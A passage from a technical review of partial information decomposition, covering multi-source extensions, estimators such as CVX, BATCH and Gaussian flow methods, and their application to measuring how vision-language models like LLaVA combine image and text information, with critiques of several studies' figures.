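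*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) proposes keeping the plain reading and changing the sum. It traces the excess to synergy that the lattice counts more than once. The film, note and checklist obey a single constraint, but it appears under three labels because each fact is the exclusive-or of the other two. For three variables whose target is all three, Lyu and colleagues subtract one copy of the repeated amount, which gives the correct 3 − 1 = 2 bits. For the general case, they suggest recording the relations between components explicitly, for example in a hypergraph (a network whose links can join more than two items), but they have not yet worked out such a decomposition.

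Matthias and colleagues object to abandoning the sum rule. They argue that a source's information about the target is either available from another source or not, so if the redundant and unique parts don't add up to that information, at least one of them is misnamed.

### Working with fewer components

**Grouping the sources into two blocks** makes the two-source equations and their consequences apply again. In the checklist example, suppose the film is one block and the note and checklist are the other. The film gives 1 bit, the other block gives 2, and both together give 2. The film adds nothing to the other block, so every non-negative measure finds one redundant bit and one bit unique to the note and checklist. This removes the contradiction, but the result is the same whichever source is on its own. An auditor who tried all three groupings might conclude that every source is dispensable,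 when the hospital could drop only one of them.

The choice of blocks also affects what counts as synergy. If the film and the note interact and the vital signs are irrelevant, grouping the note with the vital signs still produces synergy between the blocks, but doesn't show that the note is responsible. Grouping the note with the film hides the synergy inside one block. Rauh and colleagues prove that under BROJA, a source's unique information never rises when the other block grows, and redundancy never falls when either block grows. Synergy can rise or fall when a block grows.

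With few sources, it is possible to compare many groupings. Van Santen and colleagues count 6 pairs of blocks for three sources and 301 for six, including pairs that leave some sources out. But the results for different pairs may be inconsistent. In their random distributions with three or four sources, 21% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of distribution, had no non-negative decomposition that matched Hi-Fi's result on every pair at once.

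Lyu and colleagues measure a source's unique information by treating all the other sources as one block. They replace the source with a substitute that has the same relationship to the target but is otherwise independent of the other sources, then calculate how much information about the target the substitute adds to theirs. This works for any number of sources, but Liardi and colleagues note that the two-source version can assign unique information to identical sources. If a film reading is right nine times in ten and the note copies it exactly, each gets 0.21 bits of unique information.

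**Conditioning on one source** means decomposing the information from the other two separately for each value of that source, then averaging the results. Researchers have conditioned on text to compare the contributions of sound and video. The result leaves out any information the two sources share with the one held fixed. Conditioning can also create redundancy. In the checklist example, the film and the note are independent and have no redundancy under BROJA. But they are copies of each other among patients whose sides match and exact opposites among the rest, so they have one redundant bit given the checklist.

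**Coarser totals** avoid redundancy measures. The redundancy–synergy index adds up the information each source gives alone and subtracts the information they all give together. For the checklist example, it is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. It also distinguishes Lyu and colleagues' two systems, with 0 bits for the 3-bit target and 1 bit for the 2-bit target.

O-information treats all n variables alike, without singling out a target:

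Ω = (n − 2) H(all) + Σi [H(Xi) − H(all except Xi)]

O-information is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. For two sources and a target, it equals the co-information. Computing it for n variables takes only 2n + 1 entropies, so 226 patches and tokens plus the model's output would require 455, although each of the joint entropies involves hundreds of variables.

For the film, note and checklist alone, Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1 bit, so synergy dominates. If the auditor includes the target as a fourth variable, Ω = 2 × 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) + (2 − 2) = +1 bit, because the target repeats facts that the sources already contain. The sign depends on which variables the auditor includes. Like the co-information, O-information can be zero when large redundancy and large synergy cancel, and it does not identify which inputs are responsible for either.

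## How is the decomposition estimated for a neural network?

In the worked examples, each source had only a few possible readings, so counting cases gave the probabilities. Neural networks represent images and questions as long vectors, with 4,096 numbers each in LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2^4096 possible vectors, too many to count. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman explain in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) that traditional methods need exponentially more samples as the number of dimensions grows, and often break down beyond about ten dimensions.

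There are so many possible vectors that each occurs only once in the data, with one value of the target. If probabilities are estimated by counting, either source alone therefore seems to determine the target. The estimates of I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y) and I(X1,X2;Y) then all equal H(Y), and the information comes out as entirely redundant under every non-negative measure, even if the target is a coin flip unrelated to both sources.

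### Sources, target and cases

A study first has to choose the sources. Xiu and colleagues use the image and text embeddings, the vectors that represent the two inputs inside the model. *How Vision Becomes Language* repeats its analysis at every layer, using the vectors at the image's positions and those at the question's positions as the two sources. In later layers, the question's vectors have absorbed content from the image, so "language" information there is not the same as information from the question's wording.

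The estimates also depend on how a study represents its sources. Liang and colleagues generated points from two overlapping clusters on opposite sides of the origin and used each point's cluster as the target. When the sources were a point's horizontal and vertical coordinates, redundancy and synergy were highest for clusters on a diagonal. When the sources were the point's angle and its signed distance from the origin, redundancy was 0, although the total information was the same.

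The target can be a label, a predicted answer or a score. *How Vision Becomes Language* describes its target in one place as discrete and in another as the logit (the raw score) of the correct answer. The difference matters because a choice between two options has at most 1 bit of entropy, while information about a continuous score has no upper limit.

The components are also averages over a chosen set of cases. If every case asked the same question, the text would never vary, so it could not give any information about the output. *How Vision Becomes Language* keeps only questions that the models answered correctly, so its results don't show how the models make mistakes.

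### CVX: clustering and convex optimisation

Liang and colleagues built two estimators of BROJA, whose components follow from the smallest joint information in any distribution Q that keeps both source-target relationships. CVX finds this minimum for sources with up to about 100 possible readings:

1. It sorts the readings of each source into bins or clusters.
2. It counts how often each cluster occurs with each value of the target, which gives one table per source.
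3. It represents Q as a three-dimensional table, with a cell for every combination of an X1 cluster, an X2 cluster and a target value. Adding up the cells over X2 must reproduce the first source's table, and adding them up over X1 must reproduce the second's.
4. It searches for the Q that leaves the most uncertainty about the target, H(Y|X1,X2). Since H(Y) is fixed, this Q also has the least joint information.
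5. It calculates the components from this minimum and the mutual informations in the clustered data.

The search in step 4 is a convex problem, so a solver cannot get stuck in a false optimum. CVX is therefore exact for the clustered data, but not necessarily for the original data, because clustering can turn one component into another. Suppose the film and the note both record the same two independent findings, and the target is whether the findings agree. Either source alone determines the target, so there is one bit of redundancy. If the clusters keep only the first finding from the film and only the second from the note, the same patients give one bit of synergy instead.

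More clusters preserve more detail but leave fewer cases in each cell. Liang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the number of bins should be the cube root of the number of samples, which would allow only 10 bins for 1,000 cases. They used at least a million samples and no more than 100 bins in their synthetic tests. But at around 100 million samples, the smallest probabilities became so tiny that all three solvers they tried crashed.

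### BATCH: learning the joint distribution

BATCH works directly with continuous vectors, although the target still needs a limited number of values.

1. It trains one classifier to predict the target from X1, another to predict it from X2 and a third to predict it from both.
2. It draws a minibatch of m cases. Two small networks, one for each source, produce a vector for every reading paired with every possible target value.
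3. It builds a table with a cell for every X1 reading, X2 reading and target value in the minibatch. The cell's starting value is the exponential of the dot product of the two corresponding vectors. The table includes pairs that never occurred together, such as one patient's film with another patient's note.
4. It rescales the table with Sinkhorn iterations. These adjust the cells so that the totals for each X1 reading match the first classifier's probabilities, then so that the totals for each X2 reading match the second's, and repeat. The result approximates a valid Q.
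5. It calculates the joint information in this table and changes the two small networks to reduce it.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 with new minibatches.

With 256 cases and four possible answers, the table has 262,144 cells, which is a manageable size. The components then follow from BROJA's formulas, with the joint information that BATCH reaches, I_Q, as the minimum. (The appendices of both Liang and colleagues and Xiu and colleagues print R = I_Q. This must be a misprint, because it contradicts their formulas for the other three components and Liang and colleagues' own results.)

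Any error in I_Q affects all four components. If training stops too early, I_Q is too high, so redundancy and synergy are too low and both unique components are too high, all by the same amount. If the Sinkhorn iterations stop too early, the table may break the constraints, and I_Q can also be too low. An error in the classifier that uses both sources affects only synergy.

### Applying BATCH to vision-language models

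Xiu and colleagues study models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Because the target is the model's own output, they can read the probabilities given both inputs directly from the model, without training classifiers. The single-input probabilities are harder to estimate. The true probability of an answer given only the image is the model's average output over all the questions that might accompany it, but a dataset may contain only one such question. Xiu and colleagues use single-input predictions instead, and each step of their pipeline can distort the result.

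The method first summarises each input as the average of its embeddings. This loses the positions of objects in the image, and it can lose word order, which is all that distinguishes "Is the dog left of the cat?" from "Is the cat left of the dog?" The model still answers from the full inputs, so the averaging affects only the search for Q.

The method estimates the prediction from the image alone by replacing every text embedding with random noise, and the prediction from the text alone by replacing every image embedding. The noise has the same mean and spread as real embeddings in each dimension, which keeps its scale normal but does not make it resemble a real sentence or picture. Replacing the text also removes the answer options and the instruction to reply with a letter.

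The resulting predictions may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a model answers yes to 80% of questions when given both inputs, but assigns yes and no equal probability for every image when the text is noise. In any joint distribution, the image-only probabilities of yes must average to the overall rate of 80%, but here they average 50%, so no Q can match both. The Sinkhorn iterations then can't satisfy all their constraints, and the components no longer describe any single distribution. Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that their components hold under this noise test, not for natural single inputs.

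Next, they score each answer option and rescale the scores to add up to 1. Rescaling can make a model look confident even when it considers every option very unlikely, so if the original scores total less than 0.3, they record equal probabilities for all options. This avoids false confidence but makes the recorded probabilities jump at the threshold. A model that gives 0.28 to option B and a combined 0.01 to the rest counts as having no preference, while one that gives 0.30 to B and the same 0.01 to the rest counts as almost certain.

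Finally, they find how common each answer is by averaging the probabilities over all cases instead of counting the top answers. Counting would record a completely undecided output as whichever option comes first. But using probabilities makes the components depend on the model's confidence too. If a model gives 60% to yes in half the cases and 60% to no in the rest, its inputs provide only 0.03 bits about its output, even if they fully determine its top answer.

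### What the sensitivity tests show

Xiu and colleagues tested two of these choices on four models. They replaced the average embedding with the last hidden state or the maximum in each dimension, and changed the threshold to 0.2 or 0.4. They report the amount of synergy on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and the amount of information unique to the text on PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions.

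| Model | Synergy, MMBench | Unique to text, PMC-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.112 | 0.665 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.088 | 0.893 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.167–0.173 | 1.864 |
| Cambrian-34B | 0.606–0.637 | 0.698 |

Where the table gives a single figure, all the variants agreed to three decimal places. This agreement may simply reflect a model giving the same image-only probabilities for every image, rather than robustness. In that case, the image alone provides no information, so redundancy and the image's unique information are both zero. The three equations then fix all four components, whatever embeddings are used. In Xiu and colleagues' example about a car and a window, all four models shown gave exactly 25% to each option when they had only the image. The threshold may have caused this, since a model that isn't given the options is unlikely to answer with one of their letters.

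The noise and the threshold could therefore partly explain why the pipeline finds a small unique contribution for images. Varying the noise would test this, but the sensitivity tests vary neither the noise nor the number of cases. The datasets are also small for BATCH, with 1,500 to 3,246 cases for training and 500 to 1,083 for the final estimate. With minibatches of 256 and eight passes through the data, the networks get only about 50 updates on the smallest dataset.

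### The Gaussian route

For Gaussian variables, mutual information depends only on covariances. Two scalar variables with correlation ρ have −½ log2(1 − ρ²) bits of mutual information, and a similar formula with determinants of covariance matrices applies to vectors. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) used this to estimate BROJA for recordings of many neurons. Once the source-target relationships are fixed, a Gaussian Q can vary only in the covariances between the two sources, so the search has far fewer unknowns than one over all distributions.

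Venkatesh and colleagues could not prove that the best Q is Gaussian, so their method gave only an upper limit on unique information and lower limits on redundancy and synergy. In *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) proved this for cases where each source and the target are jointly Gaussian. Among all distributions with the same covariances, the Gaussian one leaves the most uncertainty about the target once both sources are known. It therefore has the least joint information, which makes it the best Q.

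Embeddings are rarely Gaussian, so Zhao and colleagues first transform the data with normalizing flows, which are invertible networks trained here to make the distributions approximately Gaussian. They use a separate flow for each source and for the target. Because the flows are invertible, they lose no information and leave the components of the decomposition unchanged. However, the flows may not succeed in making the data Gaussian, because two scalar variables can each be exactly Gaussian and still have a joint distribution that no pair of separate transformations makes Gaussian.

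Before applying the flows, *How Vision Becomes Language* averages the vectors for each input, then uses principal component analysis to keep the directions in which the averages vary most, until these account for 95% of the variance. This reduction makes the calculation feasible but can discard small details that matter, such as the letter that marks left or right on a film. The paper reports that its overall patterns held with other ways of pooling and with reductions to 16, 32 or 64 dimensions, but it gives no figures for these checks.

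There are stronger reasons to doubt its numbers:

- Its appendix describes flows that take a source and the target together. Such a flow can change the mutual information even though it is invertible. For example, if Y is X plus some independent noise, replacing the pair (X, Y) with (X, Y − X) is reversible but removes all the mutual information.
- The totals at the final layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B average 22 bits. For a single Gaussian score, this would mean predicting the score with an error of about two ten-millionths of its standard deviation. If the target is instead a discrete answer, 900 cases can have at most 9.8 bits of entropy, even if every answer is different.
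- The paper sets redundancy to the smaller of the two single-source informations, which should always leave one source with no unique information. Yet both sources have some in five of the six tasks.

*How Vision Becomes Language* advises caution about its absolute values and relies on trends across layers. However, a trend is informative only if the errors are similar at every layer, which is hard to establish without knowing what causes them.

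### Synergy that a Gaussian model cannot detect

Gaussian variables can be synergistic, but only through their pairwise correlations. Suppose a scan measures the severity of a disease with a large error that depends on the patient's size, and the note records the size. The note alone gives no information about severity, but it helps correct the scan. If severity has a variance of 1, the scan's error has a variance of 4, and the note measures that error with noise of variance 0.25, then the scan alone gives 0.16 bits of information about severity and the two together give 1.20. The difference of 1.04 bits is synergy. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that Gaussian variables can only approach pure synergy, as the error grows and the scan alone becomes useless.

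In the exclusive-or example, the side in the film, the side in the note and whether they match are independent in pairs, so every covariance between them is 0. A Gaussian formula therefore gives 0 bits in total instead of 1 bit of synergy. Separate flows for the three variables can't fix this, because transforming each variable separately leaves every pair independent.

A Gaussian estimator can give low synergy even when a model compares its inputs, as it would have to do to detect a wrong-side error. Calculating synergy requires both the smallest joint information and the actual joint information, and an estimate of the latter based on covariances will miss any part that comes from higher-order relationships. Zhao and colleagues' proof does not solve this problem because it concerns the smallest joint information, which depends only on how each source relates to the target.

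### Bias and larger numbers of sources

Small samples also inflate the estimates. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, each source has 250 features, and none of the features is related to the target. By chance, a linear fit will explain about a quarter of the target's variance from either source and about half from both. The Gaussian formula converts these fractions to 0.21, 0.21 and 0.50 bits. For a single-number target, BROJA equals MMI, so the estimated decomposition has 0.21 bits of redundancy and 0.29 bits of synergy, when both should be zero.

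Venkatesh and colleagues were the first to propose a correction for the bias that limited samples cause in a partial information decomposition (PID), though they describe it as heuristic. It does not correct errors from assuming that the data are Gaussian.

In *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) extend the Gaussian approach to any number of sources without a search for Q. They apply the substitution behind their measure of unique information to groups of sources as well, rather than estimating BROJA. Comparing the information in different sets of substitutes gives each source's unique information, the total synergy and the synergy of each order (pairs, triples and so on). They define redundancy only for two sources.

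The formulas were tested on a system with five sources. The noise in two of the sources cancelled when the two were added, and the noise in the other three cancelled only when all three were added. With 1,000 samples, the average estimates were within about 0.003 bits of the exact values. But the exact values are not easy to interpret. The synergy was 5.4 bits for pairs and 4.7 bits for triples, as intended, but it was also 0.5 bits for groups of four and −1.3 bits for all five, although no interactions were designed at those levels.

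Computing total synergy and unique information took less than a second for 300 sources, so the method could handle individual patches and words. Computing the synergy of every order exceeded the 1,000-second limit at 15 sources.

### Accuracy on data with known answers

Both of Liang and colleagues' estimators reproduced BROJA's exact values for "and", "or" and exclusive-or to two decimal places. Each source in these tests can take only two values, so they check the optimisation but not how well the estimators perform on long vectors.

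A harder test used three random vectors of 50 numbers each. One vector contributed to both sources, and the other two contributed to only one source each. Fixed transformations turned these vectors into the final inputs. The label depended on different combinations of the three vectors. The table shows the nonzero components in bits.

| Label depends on | Expected | CVX | BATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
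| Shared vector | R 0.58 | R 0.16, S 0.05 | R 0.29, U1 0.02, U2 0.02 |
| Vector only in X1 | U1 0.56 | U1 0.16, S 0.05 | U1 0.30 |
| Both unshared vectors | S 0.56 | R 0.07, U2 0.01, S 0.14 | R 0.11, U1 0.02, U2 0.02, S 0.15 |
| Half of each vector | R 0.13, S 0.27 | R 0.04, U1 0.01, S 0.07 | R 0.06, U1 0.01, U2 0.01, S 0.06 |

The estimators found the right main component in the first three rows, but BATCH recovered only about half of the expected information and CVX less than 40%. The proportions were also wrong in the last row, where BATCH found equal amounts of synergy and redundancy instead of twice as much synergy.

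The expected values are approximate. Liang and colleagues estimated the totals from the accuracy of the best models and assigned them to components according to how they had generated the labels. A label that depends on two unshared vectors need not be purely synergistic under BROJA. BROJA gives the alarm example 0.31 bits of redundancy, although its two inputs are also independent. Some of the redundancy in the third row may therefore be real, but this would not explain the missing information.

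For real datasets, Liang and colleagues compared their estimates with human ratings of 50 cases per dataset. The estimates and ratings had the same largest component in four of the six datasets. The researchers rescaled the ratings to have the same total as the estimates, so this comparison can't show whether the estimated totals are too low.

The Gaussian methods do well when the data suit them. Venkatesh and colleagues' estimates matched the known answers for several one-dimensional systems, and for combinations of those systems in which BROJA and MMI differ. Zhao and colleagues report that their method is more accurate and more efficient than earlier estimators on various synthetic examples.

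### How many cases are enough?

A PID can't be more reliable than the mutual information estimates it divides up. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that how well neural networks estimate mutual information between long vectors depends less on the vectors' length than on the number of hidden factors linking them. They generated pairs of 500-dimensional vectors with 4 bits of mutual information. When 10 hidden factors carried this information, 256 samples were enough for an accurate estimate. With 100 factors, the networks recovered only part of it even from about 100,000 samples, and with 500 factors the estimates were not reliable at any sample size tested.

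This is encouraging for studies of vision-language models if only a few factors in the image and question affect the answer, but the number of such factors is not known in advance. Pretraining can help. On noisy photographs, estimates from a network trained from scratch kept rising up to about 100,000 samples, while those from a frozen, pretrained network soon stabilised. Normalizing flows do not reduce the number of samples needed, because they keep all the dimensions. Compressing each variable separately reduces the dimensions, but Abdelaleem and colleagues warn that it can lose the signal the two variables share, which is also a risk with principal component analysis.

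Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend a simple check that would also work for a PID. An auditor would divide the data into two, three or more equal parts, repeat the estimate on each part, and see whether the average changes as the parts get smaller. If it changes along a straight line, the auditor can extrapolate to an unlimited sample. If it curves sharply, they advise reporting that the estimate failed. On pairs of noisy images of handwritten digits that shared only the digit, the procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs, close to the true value of 3.32. It also indicated that fewer than about 4,000 pairs would give an underestimate.

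*How Vision Becomes Language* instead computes bootstrap intervals by resampling the same cases. These intervals measure how much an estimate varies but can miss a bias that affects every resample. An auditor would also need to check each component separately, because the components can shift while the total stays the same.

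## What has been found in vision-language models?

LLaVA-1.5-7B is an open model that passes image features to a language model with 7 billion parameters. Three teams have decomposed the information behind its outputs. One found mostly synergy, another found that about 82% of the information was unique to language, and the third found that text and image made similar unique contributions. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams chose different sources and targets.

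### Synergy in 26 models

Xiu and colleagues compared 26 open models from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. Their sources were the image and the text as they enter the model, and their target was the model's own choice among two to four options. They used MMBench, PMC-VQA, POPE (which asks whether an object is in a photograph) and Reefknot (which asks how two objects in a photograph are related).

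The information unique to the image was small throughout, and so was redundancy except on POPE, so the results mainly concern synergy and the information unique to the text. Synergy had a larger share on MMBench and POPE, which Xiu and colleagues call synergy-driven. The text's unique share was larger on Reefknot and PMC-VQA, which they call knowledge-driven, and accuracy there was typically 20–30% lower. These labels describe how the models behaved, so a medical question may well need the image even if most models answer it from the wording.

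The table shows rank correlations across the 26 models.

| Test | Synergy and accuracy | Text-unique information and accuracy | Co-information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.19 | −0.76 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 | −0.01 | −0.70 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.31 | −0.35 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.41 | −0.59 | 0.40 |

On MMBench and POPE, models with more synergy were clearly more accurate. On Reefknot, neither synergy nor text-unique information correlated with accuracy to a statistically significant degree. Co-information, which needs no redundancy measure, predicted accuracy about as well as synergy on three tests and better on PMC-VQA. The full decomposition therefore adds little to the ordinary mutual information terms for predicting accuracy.

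Some of the correlation may reflect whether models follow the required answer format. Xiu and colleagues count an answer as wrong unless its first token is the letter of the right option, and older models such as InstructBLIP and Fuyu tend to reply in sentences. Such models may also give the option letters little probability, in which case the pipeline records equal probabilities for all options and measures no information of any kind. Ignoring the format would then lower both accuracy and synergy. Format probably isn't the main explanation, though, because ignoring it would also lower total information, which has a correlation of only 0.16 with accuracy on POPE.

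Model families kept their relative positions across the tests. InternVL2.5, InternVL3, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL had more synergy, while Gemma3 and Cambrian had more information unique to the text. Within families, size increases that raised accuracy more on MMBench and POPE also tended to raise synergy more. Across the ten increases that Xiu and colleagues list, the change in accuracy has a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the change in synergy's share and −0.42 with the change in the text's unique share. One exception is Qwen2.5-VL, which gained 1.3 points of accuracy from 3 to 7 billion parameters while synergy's share fell by 6.3 points.

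Xiu and colleagues retrained the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 to find out when synergy appears. The first stage trains only the projector, a small network that converts image features into vectors the language model can use. The second stage, visual instruction tuning, trains the projector and the language model together on instructions and answers about images. Synergy and text-unique information stayed low throughout the first stage and rose in the second. By the end, the largest component was synergy in the 7B model and text-unique information in the 13B model. Part of the rise could come from the models learning to answer with an option letter, since the pipeline detects no information until they do.

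Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, repeated the comparison on 20 models and six tests and found the same division between tests and between model families. For the four models for which Xiu and colleagues give exact figures, the two papers' figures differ by at most 0.015 bits. The results are therefore reproducible, but the two papers used nearly the same pipeline, so any flaw in it would affect both.

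### Why images seem to contribute nothing unique

In Fang and colleagues' replication, the information unique to the image was below 0.03 bits for every model on every test, and redundancy was below 0.02 bits except on POPE. Multiple-choice questions make such low values almost inevitable, because the same photograph could accompany a question about a colour or a count, and the photograph alone doesn't show which answer is option B. The low values are therefore weak evidence that the models barely use images.

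Under any non-negative measure, if the image alone gives no information about the answer, redundancy and the image's unique information are both 0. Synergy is then I(X1;Y|X2), which is everything the image adds to the text. This includes cases that most people would not describe as combining two inputs, such as answering a question about what colour a car is. The model only has to look at the car, but the information the image adds counts as synergy because the image alone does not reveal that the question is about the car's colour. Xiu and colleagues call the families with high synergy "fusion-centric", but high synergy may only mean that the image strongly affects their answers.

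The same reasoning makes the correlation with image removal less impressive. Synergy and the accuracy lost without the image both measure how much the output depends on the image once the text is known, synergy in bits and accuracy in correct answers. If synergy is 0, the image makes no difference to the output, so removing it should not lower accuracy.

However, a model with high synergy may lose little accuracy when the image is removed. Suppose a model gives yes and no equal probability without the image, but with it answers yes to half the questions and no to the rest, always with certainty. Synergy is 1 bit whether 95% or 50% of those answers are right. On balanced questions, removing the image would lower accuracy by 45 points in the first case and not at all in the second. A strong correlation therefore also requires that images improve the answers of the models that use them. This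 may be why the correlation is weaker on Reefknot and PMC-VQA, where removing the image lowered accuracy by at most 3.8 points for the models in Fang and colleagues' replication.

If we leave the five Gemma3 and Cambrian models out of Fang and colleagues' MMBench results, synergy and the loss of accuracy still have a rank correlation of about 0.70, so the correlation is not just a difference between families. Synergy therefore tracks how much a model relies on the image, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether the model looked something up in the image or compared the image with the text.

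The redundancy measured on POPE is harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues report 0.18 to 0.42 bits. Xiu and colleagues also found redundancy, and suggest that the image and the text can each confirm that the object is present. But the text names an object without showing whether it is in the image, and the image does not show which object the question is about.

The redundancy may instead come from how the pipeline computes information. Fang and colleagues' formula compares each image-only prediction with the overall rate of each answer. Suppose a model answers yes to half of all questions, but gives yes a probability of 90% for every image when noise replaces the text. The image gives no information because the image-only prediction never varies, yet the formula returns 0.53 bits. This does not explain why, on POPE, the four components add up to more than 1 bit for 16 of the 20 models,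 when 1 bit is the most information there can be about a yes-or-no answer.

### Language-unique information in late layers

*How Vision Becomes Language* follows the decomposition through the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and its successor, LLaVA-1.6-7B. The questions are about real photographs and come from the GQA dataset. They cover six tasks, with at least 900 correctly answered examples each. The sources are the hidden vectors at the image's positions and those at the question's positions.

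At the last layer, LLaVA-1.5-7B averages 18.05 bits of information unique to language, 1.55 redundant, 1.40 unique to vision and 1.28 synergistic. The paper reports a language share of about 82%. Its abstract reports synergy below 2%, but 1.28 of the 22.28 total bits is 5.7%, and the share ranges from 2.5% to 11% across the tasks. Applying the paper's stated rule for redundancy to its totals would raise synergy to 12%, still far below the language share.

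When the model has to choose an object's category, language-unique information is only 48% of the total and redundancy is 24%, perhaps because both the image and the question indicate the category. In four of the other tasks, language-unique information is more than 90% of the total.

Vision-unique information is highest around the first layer and then declines, while language-unique information rises sharply from about layer 19. LLaVA-1.6-7B can use up to four times as many image tokens, but its components change across layers in almost the same way (average correlation 0.96). The paper concludes that these models translate visual evidence into language and make their decisions there, rather than fusing the two inputs.

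That conclusion depends on translation and fusion being alternatives. But a model that fuses its inputs in an earlier layer could produce the same result, because the question's vectors already contain information from the image by the late layers.

In the wrong-side problem, where the image shows one side and the question names one, there is 1 bit of synergy at the input. Suppose a middle layer compares the two sides and writes the result into the question's vectors. From that layer on, the question's vectors alone give the answer and the image's vectors alone still give nothing, so the decomposition shows 1 bit unique to language, even though the answer depends on the image as much as before. The language-unique component therefore shows where in the model the information is, not which input it came from.

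*How Vision Becomes Language* tests its account by blocking the attention that carries information from the image to the question's positions in every layer of LLaVA-1.6-7B. It predicted that blocking would trap visual information at the image's positions and raise both synergy and the total. The table gives the last-layer values in bits, before and after blocking.

| Task | Unique to language | Unique to vision | Synergy | Total |
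|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a relation | 21.48 → 23.14 | 0.72 → 0.85 | 0.85 → 1.07 | 23.20 → 25.20 |
| Logic about objects | 14.09 → 14.63 | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.45 → 0.49 | 15.45 → 16.09 |
| Attribute queries | 27.98 → 30.63 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.25 | 29.02 → 31.93 |
| Comparing attributes | 23.23 → 23.14 | 0.08 → 0.01 | 0.83 → 0.82 | 24.40 → 24.24 |
| Choosing an attribute | 13.73 → 13.27 | 2.33 → 2.47 | 1.85 → 1.76 | 19.18 → 18.77 |
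| Choosing a category | 14.17 → 13.79 | 5.20 → 5.43 | 3.50 → 3.37 | 30.56 → 30.29 |

All three predictions held in only two of the six tasks, choosing a relation and logic about objects. A further prediction in the paper, that tasks with high redundancy would change little, fits the results for choosing attributes and choosing categories. It does not explain the result for comparing attributes, where redundancy is low and vision-unique information fell.

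The language column is a bigger problem for the paper's account. With the route blocked, language-unique information rose in three tasks and fell by no more than 3.3% in the others. If the question's vectors got much of their late information from the image, blocking the route should have removed much of it. Perhaps most of that information came from the question's wording.

The paper describes its target in two ways, and the result could also depend on which description is correct. If the target is the model's own score for the answer, blocking changes the target as well as the source. The score would depend more on the question's wording, so the question's vectors could remain just as informative about it while containing nothing from the image. This explanation doesn't apply if the target is the correct answer. The paper does not report how many answers became wrong after blocking, which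 would show whether the blocked route affected the model's answers.

### Three descriptions of one model

The third description of LLaVA-1.5-7B comes from Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), who also studied BLIP, PaliGemma2-3B and SmolVLM-500M in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*. They sorted the image, text and output embeddings into clusters, then computed BROJA with a fast iterative method. A source's score is its share of the unique information, so the text's score is U2 / (U1 + U2).

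The text scored between 52% and 59% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, depending on the dataset. SmolVLM, the smallest model, had the highest text score on any dataset, at 65% on NLVR2, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is true of a pair of images. In PaliGemma2, the image scored slightly higher than the text on NLVR2.

Because the score leaves out redundancy and synergy, it can't show whether a model combines its inputs. For the exclusive-or, both unique components are 0, so the score is undefined. Damaging an input can also raise its score. Adding noise to the images raised the image's average score from 42.6% to 44.9%, and shuffling the words raised the text's score from 57.4% to 61.2%. A higher score therefore doesn't mean the model is getting more usable information from that input.

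Some of the published scores don't match the formula either. In one example, the text has 0.35 bits of unique information and the image has 0.86, so the text should score 29%, but Amit and colleagues report 57%.

| | Xiu and colleagues | *How Vision Becomes Language* | Amit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Embeddings at the input | Hidden vectors at each layer | Clustered embeddings |
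| Target | The model's choice of option | The correct answer or its score | Clustered output embeddings |
| Questions | MMBench and PMC-VQA | Six GQA tasks, correct answers only | Five benchmarks, including GQA |
| Estimator | BATCH | Flows and Gaussian formulas | Clustering and iterative fitting |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Synergy is the largest component | About 82% unique to language | Text has 52–59% of the unique information |

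The choice of sources, either input embeddings or late hidden vectors, could account for most of the conflict between the first two studies. With input embeddings, information that requires both the image and the question counts as synergy. With late hidden vectors, the same information counts as unique to language once the model has written it into the question's positions. Both results could therefore be correct for the same model.

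The two papers' layer-by-layer results differ for a similar reason. Xiu and colleagues keep the sources fixed at the input and change the target, which is the answer each layer would give if it were the last. They read off this answer with a technique called the logit lens. In LLaVA-1.5, text-unique information peaks in the second-to-last layer and then drops, while synergy jumps. This means the final answer depends more on the image than the previous layer's answer did. *How Vision Becomes Language* changes the sources from layer to layer, so the late rise it reports in language-unique information describes where the information has moved.

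Differences between the estimators widen the gap between the results. Xiu and colleagues' noise test counts almost everything the image contributes as synergy, while the Gaussian formulas in *How Vision Becomes Language* can underestimate synergy.

Studies also differ in their **targets and questions**. When the target is an option letter, the text is necessary for almost every answer, because the letter means nothing without the list of options. The score of a correct answer can also depend on how common the answer is or how easy the question is, and the wording may reveal both. Keeping only correct answers, as *How Vision Becomes Language* does, removes cases in which the model failed to combine its inputs.

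The studies change all of these factors at once, so their results can't show how much each one matters. A direct test would replace the input embeddings with late hidden vectors and keep the model, questions, target and estimator the same. If the explanation above is right, synergy should turn into language-unique information.

Some narrower comparisons come close to changing only one factor. Xiu and colleagues used the same models and pipeline on all four tests, so the questions or their format must have caused the shift from synergy to text-unique information. Amit and colleagues compared ways of connecting the two inputs and found that the image's share of unique information was 55.3% when attention ran from the image to the text, and 38.5% when it ran from the text to the image. The architecture can therefore change which input seems to dominate.

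### Video and audio with the question held fixed

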